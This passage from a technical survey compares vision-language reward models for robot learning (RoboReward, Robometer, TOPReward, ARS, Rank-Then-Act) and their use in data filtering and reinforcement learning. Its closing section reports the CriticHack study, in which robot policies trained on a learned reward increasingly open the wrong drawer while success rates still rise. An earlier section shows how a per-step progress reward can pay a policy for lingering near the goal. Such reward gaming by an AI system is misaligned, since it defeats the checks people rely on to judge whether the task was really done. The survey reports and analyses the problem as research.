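| Rank | Model | MAE, all datasets | MAE, RoboArena only |
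|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

RoboReward 8B's scores are off by about two-thirds of a point on average. A program that always answered 3 would be off by an average of 1.2 points if all five scores were equally common.

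GPT-5 mini may have had an unfair advantage because it planned the changed instructions and checked their scores, and the human checkers could read its reasoning next to each example. On RoboArena, where people gave the original scores, it did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B. Training also seems to help less there, with RoboReward 8B improving on Qwen3-VL 8B by 0.08, compared with 0.23 overall.

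Google trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on robot data, partly to judge progress, yet it ranked eleventh. Lee and colleagues show two of its mistakes on a real drawer. It gave a score of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and a score of 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. When they asked it to describe the failed attempt, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and pulled.

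The overall figures are averages that weight all 23 datasets equally, whether a dataset has 1,000 test examples or 19. Results vary widely between datasets, as these five show.

| Dataset | RoboReward 8B | Qwen3-VL 8B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Pick Place | 0.100 | 0.540 | 0.480 | 0.750 |
| LSMO | 0.493 | 1.423 | 0.676 | 0.521 |
| Berkeley MVP | 0.577 | 0.817 | 0.408 | 1.394 |
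| Austin VIOLA | 1.200 | 0.700 | 0.317 | 0.300 |
| UTokyo xArm Bimanual | 1.394 | 1.085 | 1.592 | 2.070 |

Training lowered the 8B model's error on 19 of the 23 datasets and raised it on three. On Austin VIOLA, which contains household tasks such as setting a table, RoboReward 8B is much worse than the model it started from and has nearly four times GPT-5 mini's error. VIOLA's small number of training examples (167) can't fully explain this, because LSMO supplied only 97 and the model improved more on it than on any other dataset. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model will work best on a particular robot, and testing the models on a few dozen labelled attempts from that robot would be a better one.

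### How Robometer learns from comparisons

RoboReward is trained to give one score per attempt. Robometer is trained to score every frame and to pick the better of two attempts. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) added the comparisons to make use of failed recordings, because it is hard to judge how far a failed attempt had got at each frame but easy to rank it below a successful one.

Robometer is based on Qwen3-VL 4B. It takes an instruction and one or two videos of eight frames each. It adds a marker after each frame of the first video, and small added networks use the model's internal state at that marker to predict progress and whether the task is complete. Each marker has access only to the frames before it, so the model can score an attempt that is still under way. A final marker, after the second video, is used to compare the two videos. Both have the same number of frames so that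 the model can't use length to tell which is better.

Training minimises the sum of three losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}},$$

for the comparison, the progress scores and the success predictions. The progress targets for successful recordings are the familiar $t/T$, with a correction. People often leave the camera running after the task is done, so the researchers watched ten videos from each source to find where the task usually ends. They say this took about two minutes per source.

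The pairs for comparison come from three places:

- **Attempts of different quality.** A successful attempt beats a failed one at the same task.
- **Attempts at different tasks.** The attempt that matches the instruction wins, and the target progress for the other is 0 throughout.
- **Rewound videos.** A successful video beats a copy that runs partly backwards. In the drawer example, the copy would show the drawer opening and then sliding shut, with progress targets that rise and fall accordingly.

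Liang and colleagues trained their model on about 1.06 million videos with instructions, showing people and 21 kinds of robot. They tested it on RBM-EVAL-OOD, recorded in new scenes at three universities. The table shows how the results changed as they added comparisons and then failed recordings. Kendall's correlation again compares attempts by their final scores, and the last column is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

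| Training | VOC | Kendall's correlation | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons help a great deal even without any real failures. VOC hardly changes, so a team that tested only on successful videos would have missed the improvement. Of the three kinds of pair, the rewound videos mattered most, although they are the easiest to make. Leaving them out lowered Kendall's correlation to 0.48.

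Having the model compare the two videos directly also matters. When Liang and colleagues had the model score each video separately, as RL-VLM-F's reward function does with images, Kendall's correlation was only 0.33.

RoboReward 4B, which starts from the same base model, reached 0.50 on this test. A version of Robometer trained on RoboReward's data reached 0.55, so roughly a third of Robometer's lead comes from its training method and the rest from its larger dataset.

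Given two attempts, Robometer picked the better one in 82.5% of pairs and the one that matched the instruction in 97.6%. GPT-5 mini with RL-VLM-F's prompt scored 55.5% and 65.1%, but it was given only the last frame of each video and is no longer a strong model. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer can't distinguish the upper drawer from the middle one. This is compatible with the 97.6% result because two tasks chosen at random rarely differ only in which of several similar drawers the robot should open.

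### Other ways to label progress

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) label video frames using only their order. They take eleven evenly spaced frames from each video, label them 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and train three separate models from Qwen3-VL 8B. One predicts which of two frames is closer to the goal, another scores progress, and the third predicts whether the task is finished.

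Training lowered the progress model's mean absolute error to 0.302, from 0.378 when the same base model was only prompted, but left the completion model's accuracy almost unchanged at about 69%. Even 0.302 is weak, because a program that always answered 0.5 would have an error of 0.27 if the test frames are spread evenly across the eleven labels.

ProcVLM, from Feng and colleagues, learns from subtasks. A large VLM divides about 400,000 recordings into steps such as "grasp the handle" and "pull the drawer out". For a recording of length $T$ with $K$ subtasks, a subtask of duration $d_k$ gets the weight

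$$w_k = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{K d_k}{T},\; 0.75,\; 1.25\right),$$

where the clip function limits the weight to between 0.75 and 1.25. Suppose grasping the handle takes 80% of the drawer video and pulling takes 20%. The unclipped weights are 1.6 and 0.4, which become 1.25 and 0.75. Grasping then accounts for 62.5% of the progress instead of 80%. Within each subtask, progress rises in proportion to how much the picture changes.

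These labels assign less progress to slow stages and to standing still. But because they add up visual change, they can never decrease, and they rise even when the gripper is only fumbling at the handle.

### The case for prompting in late 2026

The strongest argument against trained reward models is that general-purpose models now outperform them. Memmel and colleagues compared the two approaches on three benchmarks. The table compares their results for Describe and Assess with GPT-6 Astra to the best published score for a trained reward model on each benchmark.

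| Benchmark | Describe and Assess with GPT-6 Astra | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| RoboRewardBench (MAE, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.665 (RoboReward 8B) |
| RBM-EVAL-OOD (Kendall, higher is better) | 0.714 | 0.648 (Robometer) |
| D&A-Bench (Kendall, higher is better) | 0.790 | 0.56 (Robometer) |

Describe and Assess had an error of 0.63 on RoboRewardBench, only 0.035 points lower than RoboReward 8B. The lead is larger in Memmel and colleagues' main comparison, which uses RoboReward 4B (0.85) and a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data (0.75). GPT-5.5 matched the 0.63 with a plain prompt, so the lead comes mainly from stronger base models. With the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, Describe and Assess had an error of 0.70, worse than RoboReward 8B.

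The result on RBM-EVAL-OOD is more convincing because the benchmark comes from Robometer's developers, although the two papers share four authors, so the teams are not really rivals. The main doubt, which nobody outside OpenAI can rule out, is whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on the test recordings, as Gemini 4 Argon may have been.

The largest lead is on D&A-Bench, the small benchmark that Memmel and colleagues made themselves. Its recordings all show one type of two-armed robot, and many of its tasks require reading, counting or general knowledge, such as spelling a word with blocks. These tasks favour large general-purpose models. But the recordings were new, so no model could have trained on them. They also exposed a weakness in Robometer, which gave nearly the same score to a robot that pressed the enter key and one that only came close. The only visible sign of success was a small change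 on the computer's screen.

All three comparisons test one of the most capable models available against models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. They show that a frontier model with a good prompt can beat a small trained one. Training can still help, as it cut Qwen3-VL 8B's error on RoboRewardBench by a quarter. Outside researchers can't give GPT-6 Astra the same training because OpenAI doesn't release its weights.

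### Cost, speed and control

Memmel and colleagues give no cost or speed for GPT-6 Astra. With the four Gemini models they measured, Describe and Assess cost 1.5 to 6 cents and took 24 to 58 seconds per video, which is far too slow if the robot needs the score while it moves.

Small models on a local machine are much faster. Wu and colleagues' trained 8B model took 0.36 seconds to give a progress score on one graphics card. The untrained Qwen3-VL took 0.41 seconds, so the speed comes from using a small model that gives a short answer. When the trained model had to write out a comparison of two frames first, it took about seven seconds.

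Many labs can afford to train a reward model from scratch. Training Robometer took about two days on four Nvidia H200 cards, or 192 card-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per card-hour, that is about $580, enough to run Describe and Assess on some 16,000 videos with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Collecting and cleaning the data is the larger expense. Most teams can avoid both expenses because the RoboReward and Robometer weights are free to download.

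Open weights also let a team adapt the model to its own robot. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on RoboFAC's roughly 11,000 recordings, using a method that needs only one graphics card, and raised its Kendall correlation from 0.44 to 0.79. Fine-tuning the plain Qwen3-VL 4B in the same way gave only 0.07, so a team with its own labelled failures is better off starting from an existing reward model.

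The provider of a closed model can change or withdraw it halfway through a project, and the same video may get different scores on different days. Downloaded weights stay the same, which makes experiments easier to repeat, but they also don't improve. RoboReward, Robometer, ProcVLM and Wu and colleagues' models all start from Qwen3-VL, and moving any of them to a better base model requires retraining. With a prompted model, the user only has to change the model's name and rerun the tests.

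### Which one to use

A strong prompted model is the better starting point for grading hundreds or a few thousand finished attempts, especially if the tasks are unusual or the instructions contain details such as numbers and labels. It needs no robot data, and the cost is modest at that scale.

A trained model makes more sense when the robot needs scores during an attempt, when there are hundreds of thousands of frames to score, or when the videos must stay on site. Robometer is the natural choice for frame-by-frame scores. RoboReward is designed to grade the end of an attempt, so scoring every frame with it means generating a new final grade each time. Labelled failures from the team's own robot are another reason to choose a trained model, because the team can fine-tune the model on them.

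A team can also combine the two. It could have a frontier model grade several thousand of the team's recordings, correct a sample of the grades by hand, and fine-tune an open reward model on the result. RoboReward does something similar, with GPT-5 mini as the teacher. The smaller model will also learn the teacher's mistakes, so the corrected sample should include plenty of near misses and attempts on the wrong object.

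## Using progress scores to select data and train a policy

Progress scores are safest when used to choose which recordings a robot learns to copy. Imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions, so a wrong score only adds a bad recording to the training data or leaves out a good one.

### Filtering whole attempts

Ma and colleagues compared two filters on their simulated two-armed tasks, where about half of the attempts had succeeded. The first, described earlier, keeps an attempt if its VOC is at least 0.5. For the second, they showed the same model the whole video and asked whether the robot had succeeded. In the table, precision is the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, and recall is the share of successes the filter accepted.

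| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, no example in the prompt | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| VOC, one example | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Direct question | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Direct question, reasoning first | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The direct question found about as many of the successes as the VOC filter did. But two out of three attempts that it accepted had failed, a worse mix than the unfiltered recordings. (The figures are probably averages over tasks with different success rates. In a single pool with equal numbers of successes and failures, a recall of 0.73 would give a precision of at least 0.42, even if the model accepted every failure.)

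Ma and colleagues then trained an imitation policy on the attempts that each filter kept. The VOC filter led to better policies than the direct question, which often did worse than no filter. The exact VOC threshold mattered little, as every value they tried from 0 to 0.75 beat training on all the recordings. Performance dipped slightly at 0.75, where little data remained. These results come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models answer the direct question more accurately, so it makes sense to try both filters on a few dozen labelled attempts.

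### Weighting the steps of a demonstration

A filter treats every step of an attempt alike, although a good demonstration can contain a clumsy grasp. Advantage-weighted regression keeps all the steps but makes the policy copy some more strongly than others. With $v_k$ for the progress score at step $k$, Ma and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(\tau\,(v_{k+1}-v_k)\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid o_k)\big].$$

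Here $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid o_k)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action $a_k$ given the observation $o_k$. The weight uses the rise in the score in place of the action's advantage, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that rise affects the weight. With $\tau = 0$, every weight is 1 and the training is ordinary imitation.

Suppose $\tau = 2$. If the robot pulls the drawer and the score rises from 0.30 to 0.55, that step gets a weight of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. A step that leaves the score unchanged gets a weight of 1. If the gripper slips and the score falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the weight is $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$. The policy still learns to copy the slip, but with only a third of the weight given to the pull.

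The researchers tested this on a real two-armed robot, using successful demonstrations of uneven quality and one example in GVL's prompt. The table gives successes out of ten trials, with partial credit on some tasks.

| Task | Plain imitation | Weighted by GVL | Average VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 5 | 7 | 0.73 |
| Fold a dress | 7 | 7 | 0.66 |
| Close a laptop | 6.5 | 9 | 0.59 |
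| Put a bowl in a rack | 6 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Hand over a pen | 0 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| Remove gears | 7 | 4.67 | 0.19 |
| Open a drawer | 6 | 4 | 0.09 |

Weighting helped on four tasks, made no difference on one and hurt on two. The total rose only from 37.5 to about 40 out of 70, which could easily be chance. The results by task are more informative, because the two tasks it hurt had the lowest VOC. The overhead camera didn't show the drawer or the gears clearly enough, so the weights for those tasks were mostly noise. A team can compute the VOC on a few demonstrations before training and stick to plain imitation if it is close to zero.

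Chen and colleagues did much the same with TOPReward, which scores a video by the log-probability that the model answers "True". Their weight for step $k$ is

$$w_k = \min\big\{\exp\big(\beta\,(r_k - r_{k-1})\big),\; \delta_{\max}\big\},$$

with $\beta = 0.2$ and a cap of $\delta_{\max} = 2$. In the earlier drawer example, where the raw score rises from −3.5 to −1.5 during the last part of the pull, the weight is $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$. The cap applies once the score rises by more than about 3.5 between two cuts of the video, so one freak reading can't dominate the training.

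The policy was first trained on 200 hours of public recordings from a cheap single-arm robot, then on 50 demonstrations of each task. The scores are the share of subtasks completed in each trial, summed over ten trials.

| Task | Before further training | Plain imitation | Weighted by TOPReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car in box | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Red cube on green cube | 1.33 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Pen into cup | 1.67 | 5.67 | 6.33 |
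| Doll in box | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Pick up cube | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Cube in cup | 4 | 6 | 9 |

This is stronger evidence than the GVL experiment. If the weights made no difference, weighted training would beat plain imitation on all six tasks only about one time in 64. The result doesn't show that TOPReward gives better weights than GVL, because the robots, tasks and demonstration quality all differed.

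### Keeping the useful parts of an attempt

Weighting assumes that most of the data is worth copying. When many attempts fail, it can be better to cut the attempts into segments and drop the bad ones, because a failed attempt may still contain a good grasp and a successful one may include a minute of fumbling.

Hu and colleagues did this with their Agentic Reward System (ARS), in which one agent proposes a timeline of events and another checks it against the footage. They divide each attempt into chunks of $H$ consecutive actions and measure how much the progress score $p$ changes over each one:

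$$\Delta_t = p_{t+H} - p_t.$$

In the simplest version, the policy trains only on chunks with $\Delta_t$ above zero, which it learns to imitate. The chunks came from 4,096 attempts at LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated household tasks with several steps each, and 2,204 of those attempts had succeeded. $H$ was 10. Every policy in the table started from the same checkpoint of $\pi_{0.5}$, a general-purpose robot policy.

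| How the chunks were chosen | Policy's success rate | Chunks kept |
|---|---|---|
| All chunks | 44.2% | 100% |
| Wu and colleagues' reward model | 38.6% | 13.7% |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.1% | 77.0% |
| Robometer | 46.8% | 89.5% |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.6% | 67.9% |
| ARS | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| All chunks from successful attempts | 52.6% | 38.5% |
| ARS, told which attempts succeeded | 62.2% | 60.3% |
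| Progress computed from the simulator | 66.5% | 57.2% |

ARS and the larger TOPReward kept almost the same share of the data, so the ten-point gap between them must come from which chunks they kept. Wu and colleagues' model did badly because its scores take only a few values and often repeat, so $\Delta_t$ is frequently zero and the rule discards the chunk. A model with coarse scores needs a longer chunk or a different rule.

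Keeping only the successful attempts beat every progress score except the one from ARS. For a small team, labelling each attempt as a success or a failure is worth doing first because it takes little work. Giving those labels to ARS as well added 4.3 points to its result.

Most of ARS's advantage came from its procedure. When the same model selected data without zooming in or checking the events, the success rate was 45.4%, barely better than using all the data. Zooming in raised it to 52.3%. Having the model also check its events in the same context didn't help (51.8%), but checking them in a fresh context raised the rate to 57.9%.

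Hu and colleagues also tried ARS on a real robot that had to fasten three screws on the back of a washing machine. They divided the progress scale into eight bands and kept the top 30% of chunks within each, since a single cutoff would have favoured whichever stage produces the biggest jumps in the score. A policy trained on the demonstrations alone succeeded in 58.0% of 200 trials. Adding 3,092 of the robot's own attempts without selection lowered the success rate to 50.5%, while adding only the selected chunks raised it to 72.0%. With three captioned example images in the prompt, ARS reached 81.5%. Each figure comes from one training run. The drop to 50.5% could be due to chance, but the larger gains from selection probably aren't.

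Memmel and colleagues applied a single cutoff to Describe and Assess scores across the whole dataset. Their robot had to nudge a particular book off a shelf, grasp it and put it on a table. They had 50 good demonstrations and 100 in which the robot first disturbed other books. A policy trained on the best 35% of chunks averaged 18.8 seconds per successful attempt, compared with 28.5 seconds for one trained on all the data. The unfiltered policy succeeded at a competitive rate, so the filter mainly removed wasted movement.

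For another task, moving a red book from a shelf to a box, the policy trained on all the recordings, including 50 failures, with each chunk's advantage as an extra input. At run time, this input was always set to a positive advantage. The success rate was 100%, compared with 20% for imitating only the successful recordings, including clumsy ones.

A larger system uses a trained model to make the cuts. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve robots. One reset scenes, and the other took over by remote control when a robot got into trouble. After each round, a reward model called VLAC-CUT divided the robots' own attempts into progress, idling, mistakes and recoveries. The next policy imitated the progress and the recoveries but not the mistakes that led to them. A policy trained on uncut attempts would also learn to make the mistakes, such as dropping a beaker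 before picking it up again.

After one or two rounds, the policies succeeded in 80 to 95% of trials on four laboratory tasks. On the refrigerator task, the number of completed runs per hour rose from 10 to 19 and then to 42. Zhai and colleagues also trained policies on the same number of human corrections alone. Adding the selected segments made the gain in runs per hour 1.20 to 3.43 times as large.

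On their benchmark of 3,515 recordings, Gemini 3.5 Flash, prompted with the frames in order, judged the final state correctly in 86.7% of recordings, compared with 84.3% for VLAC-CUT. With the frames shuffled, as in GVL, Gemini's accuracy was 55.9%. The trained model, VLAC-CUT, was better at finding the moments where progress went backwards, with an average precision of 39% compared with Gemini's 22%. A prompted model may therefore be good enough to filter whole attempts, but cutting out mistakes is still difficult even for a model trained to do it.

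### Paying for the score or for its change

Imitation can only reuse behaviour that is in the recordings. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries new behaviour and is rewarded according to the score, so how the program converts the score into reward starts to matter.

The obvious choice is to use the progress score itself as the reward at every step. Suppose an attempt to open the drawer ends when the drawer is open or after 20 steps, whichever comes first. One policy opens the drawer in five steps. Another opens it most of the way and then holds it there.

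| Behaviour | Score after each step | Return if paid the score | Return if paid the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Lingers near the goal | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, then 0.8 for 17 steps | 14.8 | 0.8 |

Lingering earns almost five times as much reward as finishing. Letting every attempt run for the full 20 steps fixes this example, because the attempt that opens the drawer then receives 1.0 for each of another 15 steps, for a return of 18.0. But the fix only works if the model scores an open drawer clearly above a nearly open one, and VLMs often miss that difference.

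Paying the change in the score avoids the problem. All the intermediate scores cancel,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - p_{t-1}) = p_T - p_0,$$

and only the last score minus the first remains. Time spent near the goal earns nothing. Pushing the drawer back and pulling it out again earns nothing either, provided that the program also charges for the falls. If it pays for rises and ignores falls, the robot can earn 0.2 every time it repeats the movement.

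When the reward at each step is the change in progress score, an attempt's total reward depends on its final score. If the model wrongly gives 1.0 to an attempt that opened the upper drawer, that attempt receives the full reward.

### Shaping a reward that already exists

Potential-based shaping goes further and protects against a bad score, but it requires a trustworthy success signal $R$ to begin with. It adds a term for each move from situation $s$ to $s'$:

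$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ is any measure of how promising a situation looks, such as a progress score, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole attempt the added terms cancel as before, leaving $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the program sets the potential of the final situation to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This depends only on where the robot started, so it can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and it holds even if $\Phi$ is completely wrong.

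The guarantee also means that shaping can't give the robot an incentive to finish the task, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. That incentive has to come from $R$, but $\Phi$ can give feedback earlier, which helps the robot find its first success.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (June 2026) builds $\Phi$ from preference labels, as RL-VLM-F builds its reward. A final step maps the fitted network's output to between 0 and 0.9. The upper limit is below the success reward of 1, so reaching the goal still gives a positive net reward after the potential drops to zero.

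The researchers used small open models with 8 and 16 billion parameters to produce the labels. On seven simulated tasks, between 48% and 75% of the labels were right, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the option in the same position. The robot still learned faster with these labels than with the success signal alone. On pressing a button, where 59% of the labels were right, it also learned faster than with a handwritten dense reward. Adding the learned preference reward directly to the success signal worked about as well as using the potential formula on opening a window and a microwave door, but it interfered with learning on the button task and two kitchen tasks.

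To test how accurate the labels need to be, the study replaced the VLM on a door-opening task with a program that produced correct labels and then flipped a fixed share of them at random. Learning became clearly faster once 60% of the labels were right, and higher accuracy helped more. When most labels were wrong, the robot learned more slowly at first than with the success signal alone, but it still learned the task, even with every label reversed. These results are probably a little optimistic, because a real VLM's errors cluster on similar images and harm learning more than random errors do.

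All of this assumes that $R$ is correct, as it is in a simulator. On a real robot, a person or an automated system has to judge whether the drawer is open. If another VLM does this, the guarantee only covers success as that VLM labels it.

### Progress or success as the reward

A program can also give a single progress score as the reward at the end of the attempt, which removes the problem of lingering. Lee and colleagues chose this design for RoboReward after comparing rewards on three simulated manipulation tasks. They fine-tuned versions of the same VLM to predict success or failure, progress as a continuous number, or progress in five levels, then used each version's predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning.

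Both progress rewards trained the robot nearly as fast as the simulator's true success signal, while the learned success reward was much slower. One likely reason is that misjudging a near miss distorts the reward less with five levels than with two. Grading a nearly open drawer 5 instead of 4 is an error of one level, but a yes-or-no reward that calls it a success is wrong by its full range. The continuous score worked no better than the five levels, so the researchers used the levels, which people can label more consistently.

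They also trained policies with reward models of varying quality, from an untrained VLM to fully trained versions. Reward models that were more accurate on held-out recordings tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This supports testing a reward model on recordings before using it. However, most of the models were snapshots of one model at different stages of training, and a correlation across such a wide range of quality is little help in choosing between two good models.

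Lee and colleagues then tested two models with a real robot arm on tasks that neither the arm's policy nor RoboReward had seen. The learning algorithm, DSRL, leaves the original policy frozen and learns to steer it by choosing the random noise that the policy turns into actions. This needs little practice. Here it took 6,000 steps, split into attempts of at most 70 steps each. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

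| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Using RoboReward produced most of the improvement that human judgement did. On the drawer task, the two differed by two successes, which is too small a difference to show which is better. Using Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 added only one success on the toy task. It was also less accurate than RoboReward on RoboRewardBench, so the benchmark and the policy results rank the two models in the same order, but a comparison of only two models is weak support for the benchmark.

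### The banana and the ice cream cone

Memmel and colleagues used the same algorithm with Describe and Assess. Their robot had to put the fruit in the bowl, and the fruit was a banana. The original policy kept picking up a toy ice cream cone and succeeded only 10% of the time. Describe and Assess gave zero to attempts with the cone and steadily rising scores to attempts with the banana. After about 90 minutes the robot succeeded every time. (The reward at each step was the progress score itself, the arrangement that can encourage lingering, but here it evidently didn't stop the robot from finishing.)

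With TOPReward as the reward, the success rate ended at 5%. TOPReward gave high scores for picking up either object, so the robot could get high rewards without changing its behavior.

This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' test, in which TOPReward's scores fell sharply when they paired videos with instructions from other tasks. But a mismatch between unrelated tasks is easy to spot, whereas in the kitchen only the object in the gripper doesn't match the instruction.

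The comparison was also uneven, since TOPReward ran on an open 8-billion-parameter model and Describe and Assess ran on Gemini 3 Flash. It shows which system worked on this task, but not how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the model.

Describe and Assess can return written advice as well as a score. Memmel and colleagues tried this with a language model that controls a simulated robot by writing short programs and gets several attempts at each task. When the model was given its earlier programs and whether they had worked, it succeeded 40.6% of the time. Adding a description of what went wrong raised this to 51.4%, without any training.

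### Frame order as the reward

All these methods turn the model's scores into a reward. *Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order of the scores. It rewards the robot using the VOC, which was previously used to test scores and recordings.

In the first of the method's two stages, the researchers train a VLM on expert videos to put shuffled frames in order, with the first frame fixed as in GVL. The model writes several answers for the same frames, and training makes the answers with a higher Spearman correlation with the true order more likely. An answer in the wrong format counts as −1.

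The model then stays fixed while the robot learns. Every 15 steps, the program takes the last 15 frames, keeps the oldest in place and shuffles the others. The model predicts the order twice, from different shuffles, and the reward is the average correlation between the predicted and true orders. The reward is zero at all other steps. For the six-frame drawer video, where GVL's scores swapped two pairs of neighbouring frames, the reward would be 0.80. If the arm doesn't move, the frames look alike, so the predicted order is essentially random and the reward is around zero.

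Most of the tests used Game Boy games. Catrap is a puzzle game whose harder levels require the player to back out of dead ends, and Kirby is a longer action game. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

| Reward | Catrap level 2 | Catrap level 4 | Catrap level 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVL, untrained open model | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| GVL, Gemini 3.1 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
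| True success signal at the end | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Rank-Then-Act | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |

Rank-Then-Act beat even the true success signal on the Catrap levels, because a player that rarely finishes a level learns little from a signal that comes only at the end. On Kirby, it did far worse than the success signal. The open model failed with GVL because, before training, it ordered Catrap frames no better than chance.

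Training on videos of other tasks sometimes worked surprisingly well. A model trained only on simulated robot arms gave 87% on level 4, though one trained on people assembling sofas gave 7%. This suggests that the model learns to recognise steady, purposeful change in general, but learns rather little about the player's goal.

That would also explain the method's weak results on robot tasks. In MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, Rank-Then-Act did better than an older ranking method, Rank2Reward, when each used ranking alone. Adding a classifier that rewards behaviour resembling the expert's improved both methods. Maksyuta and colleagues observe that their model sometimes gives high scores to attempts in which the robot moves plausibly but fails the task.

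The number of frames per request is another weak point. In a test on recordings that run forwards and then backwards, so that the robot makes no net progress, the total reward still kept growing with very short windows of frames, because each short stretch has a clear order of its own. Very long windows averaged out the signal, and medium ones worked best. In principle, the reward can also favor slow robots. A window in which the drawer slides 5 mm can earn as much as one in which it opens completely, so a robot that takes four windows to open it could collect more than one that finishes in a single window.

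### Rewarding a robot before the attempt ends

GVL, Describe and Assess, ARS, and TOPReward's scaled scores all work from the finished video, and RoboReward gives a single grade at the end, so none of them can reward a robot during an attempt.

Training can usually wait for the scores, but scoring with hindsight means the same picture can get different scores in different attempts, depending on what happened next. A gripper closed on the handle might get 0.3 if the drawer then opened and 0 if the grip failed. Zhai and colleagues describe their VLAC-CUT scores this way, as closer to a forecast of how the attempt will go than to a reward for the current situation. This helps when selecting data, but it adds noise in reinforcement learning because the policy has to act before it can know whether the grip will hold.

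When a policy needs rewards during the attempt, the options are TOPReward's raw score, Robometer, Rank-Then-Act, and the small networks that learn from preference labels. Rank-Then-Act gives a reward only every 15 steps because querying the VLM more often would take too long.

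## Checking what a policy has learned from a visual reward

A reward model that scores recordings accurately can still produce a bad policy, because the policy learns to repeat behavior that the model occasionally rewards by mistake. Researchers usually check first that the model scores successes above failures, and then that the success rate rises during training. CriticHack (Luo et al., October 2026) shows that both checks can pass while the robot increasingly learns to act on the wrong object.

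Liang and colleagues had seen a more obvious version of this problem in March. When they trained a real robot with RoboReward, RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to only 55%, compared with 85% when they trained it with their own model, Robometer. CriticHack also tests Robometer.

### Training on Robometer's score

The main task is to open the middle drawer in a simulator. The simulator records the position of every drawer, so Luo and colleagues could sort rollouts without relying on a reward model:

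- **Success:** the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- **Wrong-object failure:** the task fails, and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further than it was at the start.
- **Other failure:** anything else. In most of these, the robot makes little progress.

The researchers fine-tuned a policy trained on demonstrations, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 5,040 attempts per run. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. In control runs, the reward was the distance the middle drawer had actually opened, divided by 54 mm. The table shows changes in percentage points on 512 test attempts. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of them and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

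| Source of the reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training on Robometer's score, the robot opened the correct drawer in about 27% of attempts and opened the upper one instead in 25%. The success rate rose by more than half, so tracking it alone would have missed these failures. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 percentage points in every Robometer run and by at most 4.1 in the control runs. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results. RoboReward's results show that the problem isn't unique to Robometer, although both models start from Qwen3-VL and could share a weakness.

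Robometer recommends a more elaborate reward, which adds predicted progress at each step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. Training on this reward raised wrong-object failures by 11.1 points. In a related set of drawer rollouts, the 0.6 threshold classified 89% of wrong-object failures as successes, but only 73% of true successes.

Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

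| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

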